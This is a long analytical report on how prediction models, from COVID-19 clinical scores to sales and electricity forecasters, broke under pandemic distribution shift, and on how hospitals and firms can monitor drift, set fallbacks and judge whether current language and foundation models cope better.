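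NEWS2 scored 0.69 on the same London patients, and the best single blood measurement scored 0.68 in the wider study. So a model could beat a simple measurement, given enough patients. The comparison with NEWS2 slightly favours the model, because NEWS2 is meant to predict outcomes over the next 24 hours but was used here for the whole hospital stay.

An AUROC of 0.77 looks mediocre in this literature, where the median among the reviewed models for COVID-19 patients was 0.81 and many developers reported more than 0.9. A hospital manager choosing by published AUROC would have passed over one of the best-made models available in favour of dozens whose figures were inflated.

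QCovid is a set of four models that estimate the risk of being admitted to hospital with COVID-19, or dying of it, for people in the UK who aren't yet ill. It has separate models for men and women, which use age, ethnic group, deprivation, body mass index and existing illnesses. These outcomes are rare in the general population, so such models need records on very large numbers of people. The median general-population model in the review used records on more than 1.6 million people, fewer than 2,000 of whom had the outcome. When its developers tested QCovid on separate data, it underestimated risk for the highest-risk people, and recalibration corrected this. Wynants and colleagues concluded that, subject to further testing, QCovid could be used to sort the general population by risk, and that the 4C Deterioration model, Carr's model, Xie's model and PRIEST, an emergency-department score,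 were suitable for hospital patients.

### Other countries and later waves

De Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, tested eight mortality models on about 47,000 hospital patients from 18 countries, admitted up to April 2021. Not every hospital had recorded every input, so each model was tested on a different set of hospitals. The table shows four of the models, and its last column gives the number of deaths that occurred for every 100 the model predicted.

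| Model | AUROC reported by its developers | AUROC on their own test patients | Average AUROC in later test | Deaths per 100 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 71 |
| Wang (clinical) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 65 |
| Xie | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 96 |
| Hu | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 61 |

Only the 4C score kept its reported accuracy, which had been the lowest of the group. Some of the other models were originally tested on very few patients. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on 44 patients, 14 of whom had died, so its reported accuracy of 0.83 was compatible with values from 0.68 to 0.93.

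Xie's model seems to have the best calibration on average, with 96 deaths for every 100 predicted, but it overestimated high risks and underestimated low ones. Its calibration slope, the b in the recalibration formula that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used, was 0.45, when it should be 1. With that slope and no other correction, a patient whom the model gives a 90% risk of death actually has a risk of about 73%, and one whom it gives 10% has a risk of about 27%. Overfitted models generally make predictions that are too extreme in this way.

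A new hospital cannot rely on a model's average performance. For the 4C score, de Jong and colleagues estimated that a new hospital should expect between 21 and 239 deaths for every 100 predicted. The expected range for the AUROC was much narrower, from 0.72 to 0.86.

Several smaller studies of the 4C score also found that its ranking of patients held up better in new settings than its predicted risks did. Knight and colleagues had sorted patients into four groups by score. The table compares the share who died in each group in Britain with the shares in southern Ontario, a Zurich hospital and Japan. The Ontario figures come from *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients*, the Zurich figures from *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score* (Wirth, Goetschi and colleagues, 2022), and the Japanese figures from *Clinical Utility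 of 4C Mortality Scores among Japanese COVID-19 Patients*.

| Risk group (score) | Britain | Ontario | Zurich | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–3) | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Intermediate (4–8) | 9.9% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| High (9–14) | 31.4% | 27.2% | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Very high (15 or more) | 61.5% | 54.2% | 66.7% | 50% |

The risk groups were in the right order everywhere. But a doctor in Zurich who told a high-risk patient's family that the chance of death was 31% would have given nearly twice the real figure. (The 66.7% in Zurich is six deaths among nine patients.) The Zurich hospital did not measure urea, one of the score's inputs, and high urea can only add points, so the overestimate would probably have been larger with complete data. Wirth and colleagues corrected it by changing only the baseline risk, which divided every patient's odds of death by about 2.7. They left the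 other weights alone because 55 deaths were too few to re-estimate them. Their patients were younger than the British ones and had fewer other illnesses, though the score already accounts for both.

In Ontario, the AUROC was 0.81 in the first wave, 0.74 in the second and 0.76 in the third, which ended in June 2021. With 959 patients in all, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so performance may have declined slightly or not at all. *Development and external validation of prognostic models for COVID-19* reports an AUROC of 0.753 for the score in Birmingham, slightly below the 0.767 in the score's original test.

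These studies provide fairly little evidence about vaccines and variants. Most of De Jong and colleagues' patients were admitted before vaccination was widespread, and the Ontario and Zurich records end before the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. Wynants and colleagues expected such changes to harm calibration more than the models' ability to rank people by risk, and were most worried about models for the general population.

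If three times as many people catch the virus in the next wave as in the period a model was built on, everyone's overall risk roughly triples, so the predicted risks are far too low but the ranking of people by risk is unchanged. Vaccination causes a worse problem because it doesn't reach everybody at once, so it can also change the ranking. If 85-year-olds have had their doses and 65-year-olds haven't, a model without vaccination among its inputs may now put them in the wrong order. Models for hospital patients might suffer less, since they can take account of signs of illness in vaccinated patients, such as a low oxygen level on arrival. Wynants and colleagues regard that as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

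Many models couldn't be tested in poorer countries. In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission in patients*, Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024) considered 144 models for testing on records from 11,338 patients in India and eight African countries. They excluded 35 models for a high risk of bias in the participants or predictors domain, 94 because they needed data the hospitals had not recorded, such as blood tests or scans, and 11 because the published description was incomplete and the developers did not supply the rest when asked, leaving four models to test.

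The three models that predicted death ranked patients well, with average AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.84. Zhang and colleagues' model had the highest, though it was built from only 30 deaths. A model with a high risk of bias can therefore still rank patients well. But more than four times as many patients died as Zhang's model predicted, and anyone who had used its risks to plan beds would have planned far too few.

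### Chest scans and shortcuts

Thirteen of the first 18 diagnostic models that the reviewers found in March 2020 used chest CT scans, and their developers reported AUROCs from 0.81 to almost 1. The reviewers often could not tell how the comparison patients had been chosen, or whether the people who marked up the images had already seen the model's output. In two early studies, comparison scans came from the United States or Switzerland, when nearly all data on COVID-19 patients came from China.

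A model can learn to rely on a feature that happens to separate the patients in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease, which researchers call shortcut learning. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 scans of COVID-19 patients from hospital A, which prints a small letter in the corner of each image, and 1,000 scans of other patients from hospital B, which doesn't. A neural network can classify every scan correctly using only the corner. If the developer holds back a fifth of the images for testing, the network gets those right too, because they come from the same two hospitals. At hospital C, which prints the letter on every scan, the network labels every patient as having COVID-19.

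In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 using the kind of public chest X-ray collections that many developers were using. The networks were almost perfect on held-back images from the same collections but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers examined which parts of an image had driven the predictions and found that the networks often relied on areas outside the lungs, including the markers that radiographers place to show left and right.

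Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) systematically reviewed the imaging models in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*. Their search found 2,212 papers, of which 415 passed a first screening and 62 were documented well enough to review in detail. They judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use. Some developers had taken their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from children aged one to five, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Others had used public datasets that combined older datasets, so the same image could appear in both the training and test data.

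More images from the same sources would not have helped with these problems. Developers need images of both sick and healthy people from each hospital, so that a model cannot infer the diagnosis from the hospital. They also need to test the model in a hospital that supplied no training images. Gupta, Harrison and colleagues did this kind of test in London for a model that did not use scans.

### Did the emergency justify rough models?

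There was a serious argument for building models quickly. In February 2020, hospitals in Wuhan had no tested model, few tests for the virus and too few beds. Doctors had to rank patients somehow, and a formula fitted to 200 cases might have been better than guesses made by exhausted doctors. Rough early papers also helped later ones. The 4C team drew up its list of inputs partly from early findings about which blood measurements were associated with bad outcomes.

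Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that the first studies were done under severe time pressure. They argue, however, that a wrong prediction can do more harm than none, and that urgency makes people more likely to use a model before anyone has checked it. They knew of models that hospitals were using without any published study, and of web calculators that went online while the papers describing them were still under review.

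I find the reply convincing, mainly because doctors already had other tools. British wards were using NEWS2, and an oxygen reading takes a minute. The question in April 2020 was whether a new formula was better than those, and researchers could answer it quickly. Of the patients University College Hospital admitted by the end of that month, 115 died, most of them within two weeks of admission. That is more than the 100 outcomes that its researchers cite as the minimum for a validation. One hospital's first wave was enough to check 22 models, although the results didn't reach a journal until December. By contrast, further models built on a few dozen deaths gave doctors almost nothing. Wynants and colleagues say the field ended up with hundreds of similar models and very few independent comparisons on the same patients.

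Some of the faults had nothing to do with haste. Researchers can draw a calibration plot in an afternoon and publish a model's equation in less time. Collecting data on more deaths takes longer, but several hospitals could have pooled their records, as British hospitals did.

The reviewers also struggled to keep pace. Their first version appeared two weeks after its last search. The final version, published in 2022, came out about 17 months after its last search and was the first to identify any models at low risk of bias. In early 2021, a doctor deciding which models to trust had only the third update, in which Wynants and colleagues called two of the 232 models promising and rated none at low risk of bias.

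### Better guidance since 2021

Developers in 2020 already had TRIPOD, a 2015 checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report, including who the patients were, how the researchers dealt with missing data and the full formula. Most of the reviewed studies didn't follow it closely.

The guidance has since improved. In 2020, reviewers had to mark the predictors domain "unclear" for all the early CT models because they couldn't see how the networks turned images into predictions. TRIPOD+AI replaced the old checklist in 2024 and covers machine learning as well as traditional statistics. PROBAST+AI updated PROBAST in 2025, and a reviewer assessing a neural network for chest scans now has questions written with such models in mind.

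It is harder to say whether the models themselves have improved. Wynants and colleagues stopped searching in February 2021, so their count doesn't cover later models. The recent tests of Epic's second sepsis model, which covered several hospital systems and more than one definition of sepsis, are far more thorough than the typical COVID-19 paper, but they come from groups that specialise in such tests and may not be typical. A better checklist mostly helps developers who were already going to read it. Developers broke the rules in hundreds of papers even though the rules were public in 2020, so I would expect more improvement if journals refused papers without the model's formula and a calibration plot, and if hospitals refused to use a model until someone had tested it on their own patients.

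## Monitoring and fallback: preparing before the next break

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients before adopting it can catch a badly built model, but not a later change in conditions. To prepare for that, it has to keep monitoring the model and have a fallback ready.

There are four things to watch: the model's inputs, its outputs, its accuracy and what staff report about it.

| What to watch | How soon it showed a change in 2020 | How it can mislead |
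|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as search terms or admissions | Within days | Many changes in inputs do no harm, and people can start behaving differently while the inputs look the same |
| Outputs, such as scores or alert counts | One to three weeks for the sepsis alerts | Extra alerts can come from sicker patients, from false alarms or from both |
| Accuracy | The same day for groceries and electricity, six months for the cancer model, up to two years for loans | Outcomes come late, or from a sample that no longer matches the cases |
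| Staff reports | Three to four weeks at Michigan | Staff notice extra alerts but not missing ones |

Measured accuracy depends on which cases people check. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, describe a hospital that accepts an error rate of at most 10% and checks 90 men and 10 women each month, because it treats men and women in that ratio. Suppose (these numbers are simpler than theirs) that the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The monthly check then gives an error rate of 9.2%. If nine in ten patients are now women, the true rate is 18.8%, but the check still gives 9.2% until someone updates the sample.

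### The population stability index

Banks commonly summarise a change in inputs or outputs with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into bins, such as ranges of credit score. If q is a bin's share of cases when the developers built the model and p is its share now, then

PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A bin whose share hasn't changed adds zero, and any other bin adds a positive amount.

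The sepsis alerts need only two bins, patients with an alert and patients without. Using the counts that Wong, Cao and colleagues published for 24 hospitals, 9.4% of patients had an alert three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and 20.5% three weeks after it:

(0.205 − 0.094) × ln(0.205/0.094) + (0.795 − 0.906) × ln(0.795/0.906) = 0.087 + 0.015 = 0.10

Analysts usually ignore a population stability index below 0.10, investigate one between 0.10 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model above 0.25. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these levels to an example Lewis gave in 1994 and call them arbitrary. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, similarly object that people use the levels without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

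| Weeks after first case | Share of patients with an alert | PSI, compared with three weeks before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 0.002 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 20.5% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 22.8% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 23.0% | 0.14 |

An alarm set at 0.10 would have gone off in the third week, about when Michigan paused its alerts because nurses had complained, so the index would not have warned the hospital any earlier. It never reached 0.25, which would have required the share of patients with an alert to triple to about 28%.

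The index does worse on the Munich surgical data. Emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8% of cases in the first wave, which gives a PSI of 0.01. Andonov and colleagues' published figures give a PSI of 0.03 for patients' general health and 0.05 for the surgical departments. None of these values would have raised an alarm, although the AUPR of the old tree model halved.

A banker might calculate the index on a model's scores instead of on single inputs, but the shares of cases flagged also give low values. The share of patients that the old trees flagged rose from about 7.8% to 11.2%, which gives 0.01. For the American cancer model, the share of appointments flagged fell from 34.7% to 28.2%, which gives 0.02, although the model was missing many more deaths. Finer bins could only have raised these values, but nobody has published the scores needed to calculate by how much.

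Part of the problem is that the fixed levels ignore the number of cases. Potgieter and colleagues point out that if nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases approximately follows a chi-square distribution. With two bins, the product then exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For the Munich emergencies it is 2,251 × 0.0142, or about 32, so the change was almost certainly not due to chance. With few cases, the fixed levels can instead raise false alarms. In simulations with 50 cases in ten bins, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of trials even though nothing had changed.

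The chi-square test has the opposite weakness. For a bank with a million payments, multiplying that number by a PSI of 0.00001 gives 10, which triggers an alarm about a change too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose that a bank decide beforehand how large a change in any bin it will tolerate, such as five percentage points, and test whether the change is larger. This is better, but users still have to know how much change their model can stand. A hospital with a five-point tolerance would have accepted Munich's 4.8-point rise in emergencies.

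Factories use control charts to spot machines going out of adjustment. The charts compare each new figure with the usual variation in that figure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies them to medical images, for example to detect a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with a sepsis alert varied between 8.5% and 9.6%. A common limit, three standard deviations above the average, would have been 10.3%. The share passed it in week 1, two weeks before the PSI reached 0.10.

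That early alarm would have sounded only because the hospitals were emptying. A chart of total alerts would have had a limit of 1,047 a day. Week 2 had 1,042 a day, so the alarm would have come in week 3. Eight weeks is also a short record for setting a limit, and a single hospital's figures vary more than the total for 24 hospitals.

### Detectors tested on pandemic data

Analysts can chart a few proportions by hand, but not every pixel in a chest X-ray. Kore and colleagues tested an automatic detector of changes in the data on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Patients came for imaging as usual until March 2020, when COVID-19 appeared and visits for other illnesses fell.

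The researchers monitored a model that estimates which of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, an X-ray shows. For each X-ray, their detector combined the model's 14 outputs with 512 numbers that a second neural network produced to summarize the image. They compared 500 X-rays from a recent period, normally 30 days, with 500 from an earlier one. They then calculated how often two samples from the same source would differ that much by chance, and counted a result below 5% as drift.

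The detector flagged both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed. The detector may therefore have raised an alarm about a model that was still working, but the AUROC shows only that the model still recognised those findings, which didn't include COVID-19. The labels used to calculate the AUROC also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and a new disease could affect that software too. The researchers recommend re-evaluating the model after an alarm, which seems right, because a hospital that retired it at the first alarm might have given up a useful tool.

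Kore and colleagues also created artificial changes by adding extra patients of one kind. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the detector, but for patients aged 65 or over it took 30%. With samples of 500 X-rays, the detector never picked up extra men, even when they made up half the new sample. With 4,000 X-rays, which a small clinic may take months to collect, it picked them up only after a 40% addition. In the pandemic test, the researchers had to lengthen the 30-day period whenever it contained fewer than 500 images, so a detector like this slows down when patients stay away.

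A hospital can't always avoid this by monitoring vulnerable groups directly, because the attributes that define those groups are often missing from the records, according to *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, also used the alarms to decide when to update a model. Using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, they trained a model on data from 2010 to 2018 to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They then ran it on the data from March 2019 to August 2020 in order, as if they were arriving live. Their detector used only the model's outputs, so it didn't need to wait for patients' outcomes.

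A comparison of the whole pandemic period with the earlier data found no shift, but a 14-day rolling window detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown. Testing over a long period can therefore hide a short break, as the yearly averages from the two German hospitals could have done.

Updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule. Using the latest 60 days of data gave the best results, and training for too long on new data made the model lose patterns it had learned earlier. Subasri and colleagues report that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model alone, but this figure is unreliable and may be a misprint. Even if the updated model had been perfect, the old one would have scored only 0.56, barely better than guessing, whereas the scores they report for groups of patients range from 0.75 to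 0.87. They also appear to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months that they used to measure the gain, which would inflate it. The records end before the second wave, when an update fitted to the first might have done harm.

In these experiments, monitoring inputs, outputs and accuracy led to different conclusions about the same months. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* examines what action is justified when that happens, and cites guidance that hospitals should specify in advance how they will respond to each monitor.

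### A checklist for hospitals

The letter by Finlayson and colleagues, which used Michigan's sepsis alerts as its main example, includes a checklist of 14 questions about what may have changed around a model. Three concern technology, six concern the patients and setting, and five concern behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues divide the work between a governance committee, whose members know both the model and how staff use it, and the doctors and nurses who see its predictions. The table shows four of the questions.

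| What may have changed | Committee | Doctors and nurses | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that stores patient records | Check how the new system maps each input, then monitor inputs and outputs closely | Report models that behave differently after the update | Correct the mapping or retrain |
| How common a disease is | Monitor diagnoses, accuracy and calibration | Report risks that are consistently too high or too low | Recalibrate, and retrain if necessary |
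| A new disease or other unexpected event | Monitor accuracy and give staff an easy way to report problems | Report models that recent events may have affected | Suspend or retrain, depending on the cause |
| Staff's reliance on the model | Train staff in its proper use | Watch for their own overreliance | Recalibrate or retrain |

The committee also has to reply to staff who report problems, so that they know somebody has read their reports. This matters because only staff compare each prediction with an independent judgement of the same patient.

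The supplement shows why planned changes need as much attention as epidemics. In claims from over 18 million American adults, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories changed by more than 20% immediately when insurers moved to a new set of diagnostic codes. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care deteriorated suddenly when its hospital changed data-management software.

The checklist suits changes like these, because the hospital knows the date and can prepare. It would have been less useful in April 2020, when a committee would have answered yes to at least six questions at once, about patients, treatments, how common diseases were, a new disease, patients' behaviour and clinical practice. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* does not explain how to rank those answers, and it does not test whether hospitals with a checklist notice problems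 sooner. The Toronto data also give a small reason to doubt individual items. The letter gives a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, as an example of a risky change, but Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when two of the Toronto hospitals adopted such a test in February 2015.

### Fallbacks and what they cost

An expert group hosted by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, recommends setting thresholds for action in advance. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a lower threshold for a warning and a higher one for intervention. A sudden, large change in a model that diagnoses or triages patients may justify suspending it immediately. If a screening tool drifts slowly, its maker can recalibrate it at the next routine maintenance.

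One suggested way to diagnose a failing model is to check whether accuracy has fallen, then look for changes in patients or measurements, then review how staff label outcomes. That order works if outcomes arrive quickly, but the American cancer centre would have had to start by looking at its patients' missing blood tests.

An organisation that suspends a model needs something to replace it, and each option has a cost in normal times.

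The cheapest fallback is a simple rule that runs alongside the model. In Melbourne's first lockdown, forecasting electricity use by copying the previous week's figures was more accurate than using a neural network that had not been updated. Before the pandemic, the rule's error had been about four times the network's, so it would have been a poor permanent replacement. Keeping the rule running in the background costs almost nothing, and a company can switch to it whenever it has beaten the model for several days in a row. The rule is a stopgap, since an updated network did far better than both the rule and the outdated network. A fallback also has to fail under different conditions from the model. The older sepsis checklists would not have met this requirement, because COVID-19 would have set them off too.

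Manual control takes more effort to maintain, because people have to stay in practice. Electricity experts could correct the French forecasts in March 2020 because correcting forecasts was already part of their work. A company that had automated the job completely would have had to find such people during a lockdown. Practice need not do much harm in normal times, since de Vilmarest and Goude's manual changes reduced their accuracy only slightly in the forecasting competition. But people can't take over from every model. Bank staff can't judge a million payments a day, so for fraud the realistic manual option is to write temporary rules and check a sample of payments.

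A wider safety margin is the most expensive option if it is permanent. Suppose a grid operator with an average demand of 50,000 MW keeps a reserve of three times its usual forecast error. At the French model's normal error of about 1.4%, the reserve is 2,100 MW. At its lockdown error of about 4.8%, it would be 7,200 MW, and the extra 5,100 MW would stand idle in almost every year. The margin also has to cover errors in the right direction. The French model overestimated demand, so the operator needed to be able to turn power stations down, and extra stations would not have helped. A margin that grows with the past week's errors avoids the permanent cost, but it is still too narrow on the first day of a break. Zillow could have protected itself by bidding several points below its valuations, but it would have bought fewer homes.

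The last preparation is to name a person who may stop the model without waiting for a meeting. The main drawback of monitoring is false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 models every day and counts any p-value below 5% as drift, it should expect about one false alarm a day even when nothing has changed. At 1%, the threshold that worked best in Toronto, it would get about one every five days. A person who gets a false alarm every morning will soon treat the alarms as Michigan's nurses came to treat the sepsis alerts. It would be better to monitor only a few models that can do serious harm.

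### What regulators require in 2026

Banks have the oldest duty to monitor their models. According to Potgieter and colleagues, many banking regulators require a bank's current borrowers to resemble the borrowers it used to build its capital models, which set how much money it must hold against losses. They cite rules from the European Central Bank, the US Federal Reserve and South Africa's central bank. Banks often use the stability index to check this, so an arbitrary threshold from 1994 can determine whether a bank reviews a model.

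The manufacturer of medical software is mainly responsible for monitoring it after release, according to Rotalinti and colleagues. Regulators audit manufacturers and enforce their duties to track how products perform in use, but don't normally monitor the models directly. In the United States, a manufacturer can agree with the Food and Drug Administration on a change control plan, which sets out how it will modify a model, check each modification and reverse any that makes the model worse. The plan covers changes that the manufacturer can anticipate, so it would have helped a hospital in April 2020 only if the possibility of an epidemic had been considered.

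British data-protection law adds another duty. In guidance updated in March 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office warns that unmonitored drift in any AI that processes personal data can lead to unfair treatment.

The European Union's AI Act will probably class medical AI as high-risk, which brings obligations for both its makers and the hospitals that use it. Rotalinti and colleagues expected these obligations to phase in by August 2027, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Until then, European hospitals and manufacturers have to rely on the existing rules for medical devices and data protection.

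## Whether present-day AI systems would cope better with a sudden change

In 2026, an organisation planning for the next sudden change can consider replacing its specialised model with a general-purpose one, an option that barely existed in 2020. Developers train general-purpose models on far broader data than one hospital's records or one shop's sales, and some of these models can read news and follow written instructions.

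Instacart's engineers fitted their model to predict whether a shopper would find a product, which is what they wanted, and its accuracy still fell when customers emptied the shelves in 2020. Nothing in the records of that year suggests that any model pursued a goal other than the one it was given. The failures are therefore evidence about the models' competence, and they don't show whether a more capable system might pursue goals that its developers never intended.

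### Confidence outside the training data

One argument that present-day AI systems would also cope badly with a sudden change is that they are still trained by fitting a rule to past examples. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues pointed out that a model's confidence may be reliable on data like its training data and unreliable elsewhere. *CALIBER* (2026) gives recent figures for a language model with about 7 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model answered 62.9% correctly, and its confidence was off by 28 percentage points on average. On SimpleQA, a much harder set of factual questions, it answered 5.1% correctly, and its confidence was off by 72 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell only from about 90% to 77%. However, hard quiz questions are not a sudden change in the world, and the paper's proposed training method did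 make confidence match accuracy more closely on unfamiliar questions.

A separate detector might warn users when a system faces conditions it can't handle, but the detector also becomes less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested detectors that use a coding model's internal activity to predict whether it has judged a program correctly. For one model, Qwen3-Coder, a detector's AUROC was 0.76 on the programming language it was trained on and 0.67 on others. A method designed to find the activity that causes the model's answer fell only to 0.73. For a second model, every trained detector's AUROC fell by between 0.07 and 0.12.

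*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) gave small language models a sentence about the global economy in 2020 to complete, where the right answer was COVID or coronavirus. Versions trained only on earlier text named an old epidemic, such as the Spanish flu or the Asian flu. The researchers wanted to confirm that these versions contained no later knowledge, so the wrong answers were the result they hoped for. But the answers also show that a system may respond with something fluent, specific and out of date when the right answer lies outside its training data. The version trained on text up to the end of 2020 also answered "Spanish flu", so a few months of pandemic text weren't enough for it to give the right answer.

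A language model's forecasts can suffer more from facts it misremembers than from facts it lacks. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) compared language models' forecasts with those of markets and found that confidently misremembered facts explained the disagreements better than missing facts did.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) argue in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that established methods deal only with the part of a shift that shows up in the data, so standard corrections may not help when another part doesn't. The American cancer centre's model had this problem in 2020, because its records showed that a blood test was missing but not that the patient had been staying at home.

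### One model in many organisations

Suppose 20 banks each use their own fraud model, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given crisis. On average one bank's model fails, and the other 19 banks can take over some of its business. If all 20 use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 5% chance that the model fails at every bank at once. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised a version of this concern in 2021, showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation separately and still leave society worse off than several noisier, independent ones. The rise in sepsis alerts across 24 hospitals in 2020 involved a single product, though some of those patients really were sicker.

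Separate companies' language models may fail together too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them multiplies the error's variance by

r + (1 − r)/n

Averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.78 reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. The French electricity forecasters gained from adding a poor forecast that erred in the opposite direction. A user who averages three chatbots would probably get little of that benefit.

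These correlations are weaker evidence of shared thinking than they look. The researchers calculated each error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Three independent forecasters who picked random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors correlated at about 0.86 on questions that resolved "yes" half the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that such measurements depend on the analyst's baseline for independence and on the choice of models and questions. Some choices make the excess agreement almost disappear. Whatever its cause, the models' agreement still limits how much averaging their forecasts can improve accuracy, but it doesn't show how organisations sharing a model would fare in a real crisis.

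### Systems that can take in the news

The argument that the lesson carries over only in part is that current language models can use news described in words, which the old models couldn't. In March 2020, a model forecasting grocery sales had no way to take in the news that schools would close on Monday. Its engineers had to wait for new sales data, shorten its training window or add an input. A user of a current language model can type in the news and ask for a revised forecast at once, without retraining.

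Some recent tests support the idea that present-day AI systems would cope better with a sudden change. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) asks for forecasts under a stated change in future conditions, and leading language models did better on it than specialised forecasting models that accept such conditions as inputs. They did better even when the stated condition lay outside the range in the record, as conditions did in the first week of lockdown. *DualCast* (2026) compared numerical forecasts revised with and without the news available on the day. Real news lowered the mean absolute percentage error in eight of nine comparisons on energy and stock-market series, although for one Chinese share index it improved the predicted direction at only one of the forecast lengths. *EventCast* (2026) used a language model to pass knowledge of events to a sales forecaster in four countries, and the gains were largest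 during promotions and holidays.

But promotions and holidays recur, so past ones show roughly how much sales rise, while a first lockdown has no such record. Text can also make a good forecast worse. *ReasonCast* (Yang, 2026), a study from the Chinese retail group Alibaba, found that adjusting every forecast for events raised the error by 1.68 percentage points in periods of stable sales. Its system therefore decides first whether a forecast needs adjusting. That is easy before an announced shopping festival, but it would have been hard in February 2020, when the news was alarming and sales in most countries were still normal.

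A language model may not always be the part of a forecasting system that helps. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) cites experiments in which removing the language model from three forecasters built around one did not reduce their accuracy. *Can News Predict the Direction of Oil Price Volatility?* (2025) covered 2014 to 2024, including the pandemic. Most measures of the news's tone, some of them from language models, did not consistently beat a standard statistical benchmark, while a simple count of news stories was a robust predictor.

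Language models could check other models' forecasts for mistakes. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) told language models about an upcoming promotion and asked whether a sales forecast was reasonable. All the models did worst when past promotions had raised sales but the forecast left out the coming rise. A lockdown causes a similar error, in which the forecast looks sensible until someone considers what is about to happen.

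An AI system with a search tool will still answer from old data if it doesn't identify a question as needing current information. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT told the magazine Wired that this hadn't happened. The version Wired used had a training cut-off in September 2024. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, reports that Perplexity, an AI search service, also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's system did not. Two days later ChatGPT answered the same question correctly after a web search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) concludes that the fault lay in how the product decides when to search, because OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

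### General-purpose forecasters on the pandemic years

Time-series foundation models apply the same idea to numbers. Developers train one model on a large, varied collection of series, then give it the history of a new series and have it predict the next values without refitting it (*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, 2026).

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tests three families of these models on economic growth in New Zealand. Each model received the history up to one quarter and forecast the next. The table shows average errors for the services sector, in percentage points of annual growth. ARIMA is a standard statistical method that the researchers refitted as data arrived.

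| Forecaster | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023 – Q3 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 0.33 | 5.11 | 0.89 |
| ARIMA | 0.27 | 5.00 | 1.24 |
| TimeGPT | 0.38 | 4.4 | 2.16 |
| Moirai (medium size) | 0.11 | 1.65 | 0.65 |

Moirai had the smallest errors throughout, but the pandemic multiplied its error by 15, about as much as it did for the simplest rule, repeating the last value. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues write that the foundation models regained their accuracy faster than classical ones, but this doesn't fit TimeGPT, whose error in the last period was more than twice that of the simplest rule. With only 12 quarters in the pandemic period, no foundation model beat that rule by a statistically significant margin, at the usual 5% level, on any of the four series.

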